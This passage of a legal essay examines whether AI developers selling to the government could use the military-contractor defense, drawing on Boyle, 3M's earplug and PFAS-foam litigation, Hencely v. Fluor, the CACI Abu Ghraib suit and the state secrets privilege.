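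The developer has a stronger argument if the agency compared several models and picked this one because it rarely refused questions about chemicals. The agency would then have chosen that feature, rather than bought a product that happened to have it. But the developer would have designed the feature for commercial customers before the agency was involved, and no contract would have stopped the developer from selling a more cautious model. A court would probably still reject the defense, though Scalia's example does not settle the point.

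Most sales by frontier developers are likely to look like this one. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes the Defense Department as having a smaller role in the AI market than in other defense technologies, and therefore less power to dictate designs.

A government sale also does not protect the developer's other business. If a hospital buys the same chatbot and a patient is hurt, the agency's purchase is no defense. The same is true if the Pentagon asks a developer to remove a safeguard and the developer, to save money, also removes it from the public version. The developer could have met the government's request and still given its other customers the safer version.

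### A model fine-tuned for an agency

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often on examples from a particular job. A developer might fine-tune its commercial model to sort patients' messages by urgency for a veterans' hospital. In tests, the model misses 2 urgent messages in every 1,000 at one setting. At another, it misses 1 but sends the nurses twice as many false alarms. Hospital officials study the results and choose the setting with fewer false alarms. A patient whose message the model missed then sues.

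The developer has a good argument about that setting, because officials saw the figures and accepted some loss of safety to save nurses' time, and the patient is challenging that decision. In the Ninth Circuit, however, the developer would probably still lose, because the defense there is limited to military equipment and a hospital's message system doesn't qualify.

The argument does not extend to everything else the model does. Suppose it missed the message because it reads Spanish poorly, which nobody at the hospital had considered. That weakness came with the commercial model, so the developer should be liable for it in the ordinary way. The result should be the same if the developer's engineers chose the training examples themselves and an official signed a form accepting them, as the Navy's employee signed the drawings for the *Grayback*. To prove its defense, the developer would therefore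 have to trace the failure to a particular decision, which is often difficult with a trained model.

### A system built to a detailed specification

*Boyle* applies most clearly when the government specified the behavior that caused the harm. Suppose the Army orders a drone and requires it to fly on to its destination, instead of landing, if it loses radio contact. A drone loses contact on a training flight, flies on and hits a house. The homeowner argues that a safe drone would have landed. Building a drone that landed would have broken the manufacturer's contract, so the manufacturer should win if it disclosed the dangers it knew about.

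The conformity condition is harder to apply to the drone's vision system. Suppose the Army requires it to detect at least 995 of every 1,000 obstacles in a set of tests, and it detects 996. If it performs equally well in service, it will miss about 4 obstacles in every 1,000, and the homeowner's house was one that it missed. The manufacturer can argue that the system met its specification and that the Army accepted a known rate of error. The homeowner can reply that the Army never chose to have the drone miss houses. I expect the manufacturer would have a stronger defense if the tests had included houses in similar light, because officials could then have seen the risk they were accepting.

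Official paperwork would help the manufacturer prove conformity. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* describes a lawsuit over an air-filtering system on the Osprey, a military aircraft. The plaintiffs relied on tests of a generic version of the system, but the court relied on the government's signed acceptance documents, which certified that the Osprey's own system complied. Such documents would be less useful to an AI developer, which can replace a model with a new version much faster than an aircraft can be changed. A certificate for the version that officials tested would be poor evidence about a later one that behaves differently.

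### Behavior that emerges from training

An engineer can specify a hatch by drawing it, but can't specify an AI model's behavior that way. Engineers choose the training data, the objective and the tests, and much of the behavior emerges from training. Koesters and Lemons, in *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, expect every part of *Boyle* to be harder to satisfy for AI, because specifications tend to describe functions, conformity is a matter of probability, and the contractor usually understands the system's failures better than the government does.

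A developer given only a description of functions is in the position of the air-conditioner manufacturer, which can deliver what the customer ordered and still follow state safety law. The customer may also describe the functions poorly. Skubisz-Gonzalez's *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?* discusses a mixed-reality headset that the Army ordered from Microsoft in 2018. The Army's only measure of success was whether soldiers would accept the headset, but a 2022 audit of the $21.88 billion program found that the product description included no way to measure acceptance. In 2025 Anduril, a defense technology company, took over the contract and the software, while Microsoft continued to supply the hardware. If the headset injures someone, each company could blame the other, and perhaps neither could point to a precise specification.

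It would be more useful for the agency to set a measurable limit on the model's behavior than to list the training data and the number of training steps, because an official can approve those details without considering how the resulting model will behave. The disputed version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract called for "minimal refusal rates", which shows what the customer wanted but leaves the developer to decide how far to go. A requirement that the model refuse no more than 1% of requests from authorized users would be much closer to a specification. If officials had also seen which dangerous requests the model would then answer, the developer could plausibly say that they had approved those answers.

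Developers could argue more broadly that trained models are known to behave unpredictably at times, so an agency that decides to use one has accepted that risk as a matter of policy. This argument may well protect the United States from a suit over its decision to deploy the model. It is a much less convincing defense for the developer, because it would treat one general decision as approval of every failure, including failures that no official had imagined. *Boyle* requires an official to have considered the feature in question, and the Court's 2026 reading requires the government to have directed it. A behavior that emerges from training can meet that standard, but only after someone has found it, described it and presented it to an official with the power to reject it.

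### What the developer has to disclose

The warning condition covers dangers that the supplier knows about and the government does not. AI developers often know of many such dangers because they test their models before release and then learn from millions of users. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model misreads 3% of the drug allergies in medical notes, but the developer tells a military hospital only that the model "can make mistakes" and that staff should check its work. The developer should lose the defense, because the hospital did not know about this specific problem and might have refused the model or added a check if it had.

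The condition as Scalia worded it does not mention dangers that a supplier should have known about. A developer that never tested the model on allergies would have nothing to disclose, which seems to reward ignorance. The approval condition partly corrects this, because the developer will struggle to show that an official considered and accepted an error rate that nobody measured. A developer that wants to use *Boyle* is therefore safest if it tests carefully and discloses the results in full. The "risk forecasting" that developers have agreed to supply to the Pentagon could help them use this defense, but it could hurt them in an ordinary negligence case.

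The developer's duties after the sale are less clear. The warning is meant to inform the government's choice of design, which suggests that it must come before approval. But agencies pay for AI models over months or years and can stop using them at any point. If another customer discovers a serious failure in March and the agency renews in June, the renewal is a new decision, and a developer that kept quiet would have withheld information the agency needed to make it. If the developer disclosed the failure and the agency renewed anyway, the renewal would be good evidence of approval.

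Developers also have a reason outside *Boyle* to be candid. The False Claims Act penalizes companies that defraud the government, and company insiders can sue on the government's behalf. Koesters and Lemons warn that claims about a model's accuracy or its rate of invented answers could lead to such suits. The penalties would discourage exaggeration but would not compensate an injured patient.

### Whether AI developers should have this protection

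The best argument for protecting developers is that someone has to be able to accept risk on the public's behalf. A military that could use only the safest available software might lose people it could have saved, and a jury that sees only one victim will have trouble judging that tradeoff. If the Army chooses the risk, it seems unfair to make a supplier pay for it, and a supplier that expected to pay might decline the work. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued two memoranda pressing for rapid deployment of AI and closer work with industry, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Officials who want speed will not want suppliers to negotiate over every possible lawsuit.

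The same hurry weakens the legal case for protection, because an official under pressure to deploy has less time to study a design. A developer cannot easily claim both that the program was too urgent for a thorough review and that the government thoroughly reviewed the feature that hurt someone.

The argument about costs is also weaker for general-purpose models than it was for helicopters. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in annual revenue, of which $100 million comes from the government, and liability leads it to spend $50 million a year on safety and insurance. If it spreads that cost evenly over its sales, the government pays $500,000. The other customers pay the rest, and they benefit from the safer model too. For a system that only the Army buys, the Army could pay the whole $50 million. Scalia's concern about costs is therefore strongest for custom systems, where the defense is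 also easiest to prove, and weakest for stock models, where the defense normally fails.

An agency that needs a riskier model can still protect its supplier by specifying the risky feature, reviewing the test results and accepting them in writing. Anyone the feature injures would then probably recover nothing from either the developer or the United States.

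## Mass claims against a military supplier: 3M's earplugs and firefighting foam

Hundreds of thousands of people sued 3M over two products it sold to the military, an earplug and a firefighting foam. 3M argued that the government had approved both. This contractor defense failed completely for the earplugs, and for the foam it was not strong enough to avoid a trial.

### An earplug the Army did not design

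The Combat Arms Earplug had two ends. Soldiers wore the olive end against steady noise and the yellow end, which held a filter, to block gunfire while still hearing speech. Aearo Technologies had patented the soft, three-flanged tips in 1989, and a French-German research institute had invented the filter. Aearo began selling the plug in 1999, and 3M, which agreed to buy Aearo in 2007, went on selling it until 2015.

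The fullest history of the design is in *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida. At a meeting in December 1997, the head of the Army's hearing program heard three proposals and preferred the two-ended plug because it would be easier to hand out. Aearo designed it and sent him 25 samples. He objected that they were too long for the Army's carrying case and got in the way of the Kevlar helmet, a problem he called "a show stopper". Aearo shortened the plug by 0.184 inches, using a method it chose itself, and he accepted the new samples. He never saw the design drawings. By his account, the American military's contribution was to recommend the tips and the color scheme and to test the plug against blasts.

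Aearo had been selling the plug to the military for four months before it measured how much noise this version blocked. In July 2000, two employees wrote an internal report on the results. One end was too short to insert properly, especially in medium and large ear canals, and the plug could loosen without the wearer noticing. The testers had obtained acceptable results by folding back the flanges on the opposite end, but Aearo had not designed the plug to be worn that way. The Army never received the report, which came out in 2014 during a lawsuit between 3M and a competitor.

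Judge Casey Rodgers rejected the contractor defense on July 24, 2020, without leaving it to a jury. One reason was that no contract between Aearo and the Army had ever covered the earplug's design, so Aearo had not been doing the government's work when it designed the plug. A supplier could reply that it can still pass liability costs on to the government through later orders, which was part of Scalia's concern in *Boyle*.

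Her other reason, which is harder to answer, was that the Army could not have approved precise specifications for the stem or the flanges because it had never received any. 3M argued that the samples were "far better" than drawings. Rodgers answered that accepting a finished product is different from reviewing its design, and she found no evidence that the official had meaningfully evaluated the second batch. His complaint about the helmet had left Aearo free to choose its own solution or give up the sale.

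Rodgers contrasted the earplug with the training aircraft in *Brinson v. Raytheon*, an earlier appeals court case that Raytheon won. Raytheon had designed and patented part of the rudder system without the Air Force's help. But Air Force engineers then reviewed the drawings, and the military ordered identical replacements when some rods bent in service.

3M also lost on the claims that it failed to warn soldiers. The Army official had told Aearo to leave instructions out of bulk shipments because military audiologists would train the soldiers in person. He had not prohibited warnings on the outside of the boxes, so Aearo could have complied and still warned users. Rodgers did not need to decide whether the undisclosed report or the sale of the same plug to civilians would also have defeated the defense.

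### The cost of losing the defense

By June 15, 2023, plaintiffs had filed 336,995 earplug suits, of which 254,943 were still pending, according to court figures in Quartz's *3M is paying $5.5 billion to resolve 300,000 lawsuits* (2023). Most of the plaintiffs had served in the military, and *Feres* barred them from suing the United States over injuries from their service. If the contractor defense had succeeded, they would have had little chance of recovering damages from anyone.

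The defense is unusually valuable in mass litigation because one ruling about a design can decide whether it applies to every claimant. Suppose a company faces $6 billion in claims and has a 25% chance of winning on the defense. That chance is worth $1.5 billion, far more than the legal fees. In a suit over one $1 million injury, the same chance is worth $250,000, and the company might sensibly settle without arguing the defense.

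After Rodgers's ruling, 16 test cases went to trial. 3M lost 10 of them, and juries awarded about $265 million to 13 plaintiffs, Courthouse News Service reported. 3M was able to win the other six without the contractor defense because each plaintiff still had to prove that the plug was defective and had caused a hearing injury.

3M also tried to resolve the claims through bankruptcy. Its subsidiary Aearo filed in July 2022, but 3M itself did not. A bankruptcy filing pauses suits against the company that files, and 3M wanted the pause to cover suits against itself too. The bankruptcy judge refused, and in June 2023 he dismissed Aearo's case because 3M had agreed to fund Aearo's liabilities and the subsidiary was not in financial distress. Citeline's *3M Takes Smaller Than Expected Hit For Earplug Failure* puts the cost of 3M's earlier plan to resolve the suits at $1.2 billion.

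The eventual settlement was five times as large. On August 29, 2023, 3M (2023) announced that it would pay $5 billion in cash and $1 billion in stock. 3M's securities filing lists the total as $6.01 billion, payable through 2029. Divided equally among the suits pending that June, it would come to about $23,600 each, before lawyers' fees. A companion agreement settled the cases that had already reached verdicts. No appeals court appears to have reviewed Rodgers's ruling on the defense.

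### A foam specification that left the chemistry open

3M had a better argument about its firefighting foam, because the Navy was involved from the start. The foam contained PFAS, a family of very durable chemicals, some of which researchers have linked to cancer and liver disease. It contaminated groundwater near military bases and airports. Kanner, Gautam and colleagues recount in *PFAS and the Government Contractor Defense* (2026) that 3M and the Naval Research Laboratory developed the foam together after a series of shipboard fires. Their firm represents New Mexico in the litigation, but this part of their account helps 3M.

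In 1969 the Navy issued a specification that required the foam to contain fluorocarbon surfactants, a class of PFAS that help the foam spread over burning fuel. The specification did not name a particular surfactant, and 3M's foam contained one called PFOS. After 3M stopped making PFOS in 2000, other suppliers took over with foams that can break down into a related chemical, PFOA, according to Carrier Management (2022).

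On September 16, 2022, Judge Richard Gergel, who oversees the foam suits in South Carolina, found that the specification was not precise enough to protect the manufacturers under the contractor defense, because at least hundreds of chemicals would have satisfied it and none of the manufacturers had to use PFOS or PFOA. Naughton (2022) quotes and summarizes the order from the plaintiffs' side in *Litigation Update*. King & Spalding's *Focus on Forever* (2022) adds that the manufacturers had treated their formulas as proprietary and that the government had not meaningfully helped develop them.

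The range of permitted chemicals helps the plaintiffs' case much more if some were safer than PFOS. If every one of them had been as harmful, the Navy's requirement would have made the harm unavoidable, and a manufacturer could not have met both the specification and a state-law duty to sell a safer foam. The Navy could also have been more specific. It dropped the requirement for fluorocarbon surfactants in 2019, and the revised specification limits PFOS and PFOA to 800 parts per billion, according to Sive, Paget & Riesel's *PFAS Litigation Update*.

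The manufacturers also argued that the government had approved the foam by continuing to buy it after learning of the dangers. This argument works only if officials knew what the manufacturers knew. Gergel found evidence that 3M had waited decades to disclose internal studies of PFOS, and that the delay might have kept the military using the foam for longer. The parties also disputed whether a trade group for the other manufacturers had misled the Environmental Protection Agency. At that stage Gergel had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favor, so he was leaving these questions to a jury, not making findings of fact. 3M stands by its handling of PFAS and argues that the chemicals are safe at the levels found in the environment, according to Star Tribune's *3M makes $10.5B settlement in 'forever chemical' cases involving drinking water*.

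The defense has still helped 3M move states' lawsuits to federal court. In November 2025, a federal appeals court in Boston found it plausible enough to move Maine's suit (Mealey's, *Panel Reverses, Says 3M Has 'Colorable Federal Defense' In PFAS Pollution Case*, 2025). 3M won a similar ruling against Maryland and South Carolina, which the Supreme Court declined to review in March 2026 (Mondaq, *Supreme Court Declines Review of the Fourth Circuit's Federal Officer Removal Decision*).

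### The foam settlements

The first foam trial was going to be about the water supply of Stuart, Florida. The court postponed it on June 5, 2023, because 3M and DuPont had settled with public water systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina's *City of Camden et al v. Tyco Fire Products LP et al* (2024). 3M agreed to pay between $10.5 billion and $12.5 billion and DuPont $1.185 billion, according to Fox Rothschild's *New Deadlines for Phase One Class Members in the AFFF Multi-District Litigation* (2024). 3M's payment schedule runs to 2036. Tyco later agreed to pay $750 million and BASF $316.5 million, according to Legal Newsline's *Fourth Circuit*.

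Those agreements left the injury claims unresolved. On November 3, 2026, 3M announced that it would pay up to $7.35 billion over nine years to people who blame PFAS for their illnesses. 3M expects 115,000 to 120,000 plaintiffs to be eligible, including firefighters and military personnel, according to MPR News' *3M to pay $7 billion to settle ‘forever chemicals’ firefighting foam claims* (2026). The agreement also sets aside $680 million for future claims. 3M can cancel it and resume fighting the suits if too few plaintiffs join, according to Boone's *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion to settle 'forever chemical'* (2026). A jury might then have to decide the question that Gergel left open in 2022.

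If the new agreement goes ahead in full, 3M will have promised about $24 billion to $26 billion over the earplugs, the water systems and the foam injuries. That is good evidence that supplying the military does not by itself remove the threat of very large payments, but weaker evidence of how much the defense protects a supplier. 3M admitted no liability for the foam, and the plaintiffs may have accepted less because they risked losing to the defense at trial. Some of the money also relates to civilian uses. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit notes that 3M sold the foam to private customers too, and that from 2006 federal aviation rules required certified commercial airports to use foam that met the military specification.

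Suppliers have won when the contract required the dangerous feature. Agent Orange's manufacturers won under contracts that specified the formula, whereas the military bought the earplugs as 3M's own design. Chief Executive's *Decoding The PFAS Paradox* places the firefighting foam between these two cases.

### How closely AI developers resemble 3M

Frontier developers usually start as Aearo did, with a product designed for the market. An official who tries a chatbot for a week learns about as much about its design as the Army's official learned from the earplug samples. A trained model has no design drawings to review, but Rodgers noted that courts have also accepted government testing of the disputed feature as evidence of a real review. Such tests would give a developer a much better defense than Aearo had.

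Developers would also have less trouble with Rodgers's ruling on contracts. Aearo designed its plug before it had any contract, while the companies that received the Pentagon's 2025 awards agreed to build prototypes. New design work under those agreements could meet her requirement, but a developer probably could not meet it for a flaw in the commercial model it had already built.

The foam is less comparable to an AI model, because its alleged defect was an ingredient. People hurt by a model will more often complain about something it did than about what went into it. The foam ruling would matter more if the training data caused the injury. Suppose an agency orders a model that answers medical questions accurately, and the developer trains it on private patient records, which the model then reveals to strangers. The agency let the developer choose the data, much as the Navy let 3M choose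 the surfactant.

There is less evidence that AI developers have withheld test results as Aearo did. They publish some of their safety tests, and several have promised risk forecasts to the Pentagon. But they could still repeat Aearo's mistake with the folded flanges. A developer might report that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests after testing it with safety instructions that the agency's version lacks. If the agency's version refuses only 90%, the officials who approved it have accepted ten times as many dangerous answers as they realized.

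AI injuries may also be harder to combine into one mass litigation. The earplug claimants all blamed the same two features for their hearing damage, but AI developers change their models often, and one model can injure people in unrelated ways. Claimants might have to study several versions, and the developer might have to prove its defense separately for each. Individual proof matters even when the product is the same. *No medical records, no case* (Fisher, 2026) reports that Gergel dismissed more than 400 foam cases in November 2026 because the plaintiffs had not produced medical records.

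3M was also large enough to pay, and it could spread the cost over more than a decade. Aearo's bankruptcy failed because its parent, 3M, backed it financially. A developer with heavy losses and no such parent would have a much better case for bankruptcy. People it had injured could defeat the contractor defense and still have to share its remaining assets with other creditors.

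## War zones and state secrets: Hencely, CACI and Jeppesen

Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan sought broader protection than *Yearsley* or *Boyle* offered. They argued that state tort law should not apply to combat operations at all, even when a contractor had ignored the military's instructions. Congress had never passed such a rule, but two federal appeals courts adopted one, which the Supreme Court rejected on April 22, 2026. Courts may still dismiss a suit against a contractor if trying it would expose military or intelligence secrets.

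### The battlefield rule

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, created "battlefield preemption" in *Saleh v. Titan Corp.* (2009). Iraqis had sued two contractors, Titan and CACI, alleging that the companies' employees took part in abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a U.S. military prison in Iraq. The court relied on the FTCA's combatant-activities exception, as *Boyle* had relied on the discretionary-function exception. It held that federal law preempts state tort claims in wartime if the contractor is integrated into combat activities over which the military retains command authority.

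Under this test, it did not matter whether the contractor could have obeyed both the government and state law, which was the central question in *Boyle*. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that applying state tort law to a battlefield conflicts with federal policy in itself, whatever the military told the contractor to do. A company therefore got the same protection whether or not it followed its orders. Judge Merrick Garland dissented, comparing the contract to Scalia's air conditioner because the government had not required or authorized the contractors' employees to do what state law forbade.

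The Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia, Maryland and the Carolinas, adopted the D.C. Circuit's test in 2014, in litigation over waste that the contractor KBR burned in pits on military bases. The Second Circuit, based in New York, chose a narrower rule in 2021, allowing preemption only where the disputed conduct could reasonably be considered the military's own.

### The bombing at Bagram

*Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, the case that ended the broader rule, arose at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. Fluor provided logistics there, and a military policy called "Afghan First" required it to hire Afghans wherever possible. One of the Afghans hired was Ahmad Nayeb. The military knew from its screening that he had been involved with the Taliban but approved him anyway, and a Fluor subcontractor put him to work in a vehicle yard.

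On Veterans Day 2016, Nayeb, wearing a suicide vest, walked toward a five-kilometer race on the base. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb detonated the vest. The blast killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely survived with a fractured skull and brain injuries that left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a much worse attack.

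The Supreme Court recounted that the Army's investigators put most of the blame on Fluor. Base rules required Fluor to escort Nayeb everywhere except at his work site and to keep him in constant view. At the end of his shifts, Fluor instead relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee. On the day of the attack, Nayeb moved around the base undetected for nearly an hour. He had built the bomb at Bagram with tools he had checked out but did not need for his job. He had also slept at work and left his post without an excuse. Fluor could have fired him for either, but it had not disciplined him adequately.

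Hencely could not sue the Army, so he sued Fluor under South Carolina law for negligently supervising Nayeb, letting him have the tools and keeping him employed. A trial judge ruled for Fluor without a trial, and in 2024 the Fourth Circuit agreed. It accepted that a jury could decide Hencely's claims without judging whether the military had acted reasonably, but held that the battlefield rule barred the claims anyway.

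### The Supreme Court's decision

The Supreme Court set that ruling aside, six to three. Justice Thomas's majority opinion held that federal law does not preempt a claim over conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorized. Thomas found nothing in the Constitution or any federal statute that expressly barred the suit. *Boyle* did not squarely apply, because it concerned equipment and Fluor provided services, but its reasoning counted against Fluor. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans and run logistics. By Hencely's account, it had not required Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised or let him take tools for a bomb. Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law, and probably by doing the same things.

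Thomas read the combatant-activities exception as protecting the military's own decisions, and he quoted the Second Circuit's narrower rule with approval. But he assumed without deciding that this federal interest could displace state law. A contractor that does exactly what a commander orders in combat still has a good argument under *Yearsley*. It may also have some form of battlefield preemption defense, if one exists.

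Fluor also argued that the Constitution itself keeps state tort law out of war zones, because it gives the war powers to Congress and the president. The Justice Department supported this argument, even though it had opposed the contractor in *GEO Group*. Thomas responded by citing earlier cases. In 1804 the Court held a Navy captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship during a naval conflict with France. He had followed the Navy secretary's orders, but they went beyond what Congress had allowed. In 1852 the Court upheld a judgment against an Army colonel who had seized an American merchant's goods during the war with Mexico. During the Second World War it let Pennsylvania apply its milk-price rules to a company that supplied soldiers at a military base.

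Thomas also repeated a remark from Garland's dissent in *Saleh* that Congress knows how to rule out private liability when it wants to. Congress has protected staff at certain federally funded health centers and contractors in the nuclear-testing program. It has also sent injured employees of overseas contractors to an administrative compensation system, but it made no such arrangement for soldiers who sue a contractor on their base. Thomas wrote that the war-zone setting might make this a good case for Congress to intervene. A developer that asks a court for immunity because its work is vital to national security can likewise expect to be told that the matter is for Congress.

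Contractors could not easily claim to be surprised by the decision. In 2008 the Defense Department told them that courts generally excuse contractors when the government is ultimately responsible for an operation, but it also warned them not to expect the government's sovereignty to shield them from accountability for their own actions.

### The argument for keeping state juries out of war

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, based his dissent on the structure of the Constitution and did not defend the battlefield rule. The Constitution gives the federal government the power to wage war and denies it to the states unless they are invaded or in imminent danger. Courts have long blocked state laws that intrude on exclusively federal powers, even where Congress has not forbidden them. In 1819, for example, the Court stopped Maryland from taxing the national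 bank. Alito thought a state jury's verdict on security at a base in a war zone would intrude in the same way.

On his account, the Army deliberately took a risk by clearing a former Taliban member to work at Bagram, which had suffered repeated attacks, including a 2007 suicide bombing that killed 23 people. The military wanted to build up the Afghan economy and draw fighters away from the Taliban. Fluor planned to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, so the court could end up judging that policy.

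Alito expected several harms from such a trial. Fluor's lawyers could demand sensitive documents about threats to the base and cross-examine commanders who had urgent work elsewhere. Soldiers still in service could bring similar suits and question their own superiors under oath. In future wars, a contractor would have to weigh an officer's instructions against what a jury might think of them years later. The trial judge might have to apply Afghan law, because South Carolina courts normally use the law of the place where the injury happened.

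The rules on damages give a contractor a strong reason to blame the military. As Alito read South Carolina law, Fluor could owe all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the Army was partly at fault. If a jury valued the injury at $10 million and found the Army 60% responsible, Fluor would owe the full amount, because Hencely cannot collect the Army's $6 million share. To avoid paying, Fluor would have to persuade the jury that the military was solely to blame.

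The majority did not fully answer this concern. It relied on the Fourth Circuit's view that Hencely's claims would not require a jury to evaluate military judgments, but Alito worried that Fluor's defense would. Under his approach, though, a contractor could help defeat a claim by announcing that it would blame military commanders, even after an Army investigation found that the contractor broke the rules. The Army also wants contractors to follow its security rules, and the threat of damages gives them another reason to do so. Alito thought that federal tort law should govern in place of state law, but he left open whether it would give Hencely a claim.

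The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor had been negligent. The lower courts must decide which law applies and how far Fluor may go in blaming the Army. Alito noted that the government had not ruled out claiming that some of the evidence was a state secret.

### The Abu Ghraib verdict

In Virginia, CACI, which had won in *Saleh*, faced a second suit over Abu Ghraib. Iraqi former prisoners filed it in 2008. It is the only case brought by victims of post-September 11 torture to reach trial, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026).

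According to the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), the military was short of interrogators in 2003 and hired CACI to supply them. The interrogators formally worked under military officers, but the officers did not supervise them adequately, and the interrogators told military police to abuse prisoners to make them talk. The abuse of the three remaining plaintiffs included sexual assault, attacks by dogs and threats against their families. CACI's headquarters received reports of abuse in October 2003 and did nothing to stop it.

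The first trial, in April 2024, ended without a verdict. That November, a second jury found CACI liable for conspiring to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded each man $14 million, including $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million. On March 12, 2026, the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict and rejected each of CACI's national-security defenses.

CACI argued that the government's immunity extended to it, but it never argued that the government had authorized the specific acts, and the court held that working on an authorized project was not enough. CACI also invoked the political question doctrine, under which courts leave certain decisions to Congress and the president. In the Fourth Circuit, that doctrine can block a suit if the military directly controlled the contractor's work, or if a court would have to question sensitive military judgments.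 But a court may still decide whether conduct was lawful, and torture is unlawful. The Fourth Circuit treated the *Saleh* test as a rule about conflicts with state law, and by then the plaintiffs were relying only on federal law.

CACI had also asked the United States to reimburse it for any judgment. The court held in March that sovereign immunity barred that claim, which would have left CACI to pay the $42 million alone. An AI developer with no promise of indemnity would face the same risk.

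The plaintiffs' federal claims rested on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs that violate international law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under that statute for modern human-rights abuses. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) describes how the decision undid the verdict. On August 28, the Fourth Circuit vacated its March opinion and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

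CACI therefore escaped the judgment for a reason unrelated to its government contract. Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, won on the same ground without claiming to work for the American military. The vacated opinion is no longer precedent, but its reasoning about authorization is consistent with *Hencely*.

The three men voluntarily dropped their claims under ordinary state tort law years before *Hencely* removed the battlefield rule that would have threatened those claims. Because the abuse happened more than 20 years ago, new claims would probably be too late. Foreigners hurt in future operations abroad, including those that use AI, will mostly have to rely on state or foreign tort law if they sue a contractor in an American court.

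### How the government keeps evidence out

The state secrets privilege is the government's right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. A contractor can neither claim it nor waive it. The modern rules come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit over the fatal crash of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret equipment. A court applying them goes through three steps:

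1. Formal claim: the head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and claim the privilege.
2. Review: the judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The judge looks harder at the claim if the other side badly needs the evidence, but tries not to force out the secret in the process.
3. Consequences: if the claim is valid, the judge excludes the evidence and decides whether the case can continue without it.

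The Department of Justice's *FBI v. Fazaga*, a 2025 petition to the Supreme Court, gives an example of what the government files to claim the state-secrets privilege. Three Muslims in California had accused the FBI of using an informant to spy on them because of their religion. The attorney general signed a declaration listing the kinds of information the government wanted to protect, such as whom the FBI had investigated and why. The FBI added a public explanation and a more detailed classified one. After reading them, the trial judge upheld the privilege and dismissed most of the case.

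The third step can protect a contractor. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that planned flights. They alleged that the CIA had secretly flown them to places where interrogators tortured them, and that Jeppesen had knowingly arranged the flights. The government intervened in the suit to claim the privilege before Jeppesen had answered the complaint.

On September 8, 2010, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit in *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*. A three-judge panel had earlier let the suit go forward, and the larger panel that ended it was closely divided, according to Lawfare's *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*. The majority accepted that the men might be able to make their case, and Jeppesen might be able to defend itself, without privileged evidence. But it saw "no feasible way" to hear the case against Jeppesen without an unjustifiable risk of revealing secrets,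 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. The court did not decide whether Jeppesen had immunity or had done anything wrong. It ordered the government to pay all parties' costs of the appeal.

CACI also tried to end its case this way and failed. The government withheld the interrogators' identities, details of their training, and the plans and reports for the plaintiffs' interrogations. Interrogators testified by telephone under pseudonyms. In March 2026, the Fourth Circuit agreed that these restrictions had put CACI at a disadvantage, but it found the trial fair because CACI could still deny that the abuse took place, dispute its own involvement and argue that the Army had controlled its employees.

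How much was already public probably explains a good deal of the difference in outcomes. Two generals had investigated Abu Ghraib and published reports, and the jury heard parts of those reports. Jeppesen's alleged customer was an intelligence agency whose methods were mostly still secret.

### Limits on the privilege

Secrecy can hurt contractors as well as help them. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft and wanted its money back. The contractors replied that the government had withheld information they needed to build it. Litigating that defense would have exposed secrets about stealth technology, so the Supreme Court held that neither side could get relief and left them where they had stood before the suit. The ruling suggests that a contractor cannot count on a court to collect an unpaid bill if the dispute depends on secrets,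 but it concerned contracts and does not settle how courts should handle claims by injured outsiders.

In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay wanted evidence from two former CIA contractors about a secret prison in Poland. Journalists had widely reported the prison's location, but the Supreme Court let the government withhold the evidence because official confirmation could still harm national security. The government may therefore still be able to claim the state secrets privilege over an AI system after a document about it leaks.

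The Court has not settled when secrecy requires a judge to dismiss a suit. In its first ruling on the FBI informant, also in 2022, it unanimously held only that a surveillance statute had not displaced the privilege. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that a judge may dismiss a claim because of a secret defense only after examining the evidence in private and finding that it shows the defense is valid. The Department of Justice objected that judges should not examine privileged evidence at all once they have upheld the privilege.

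The informant then retracted his account, and the government asked the Supreme Court either to reject the new test or to send the case back (Bloomberg Government, *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case*, 2026). In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2026), an order of April 6, the Court chose the narrower option. It vacated the Ninth Circuit's decision and told the trial judge to reconsider in light of the new facts.

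The open question could decide a suit against an AI developer. Suppose a developer says that a secret Army order required the behavior that injured someone. Under the Ninth Circuit's 2024 test, a judge would read the order and dismiss the suit only if the order gave the developer a valid defense. Under the government's approach, the judge would dismiss the suit if continuing the case risked revealing the order, even if the order would have shown that the developer's claim was wrong.

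### A model on a classified network

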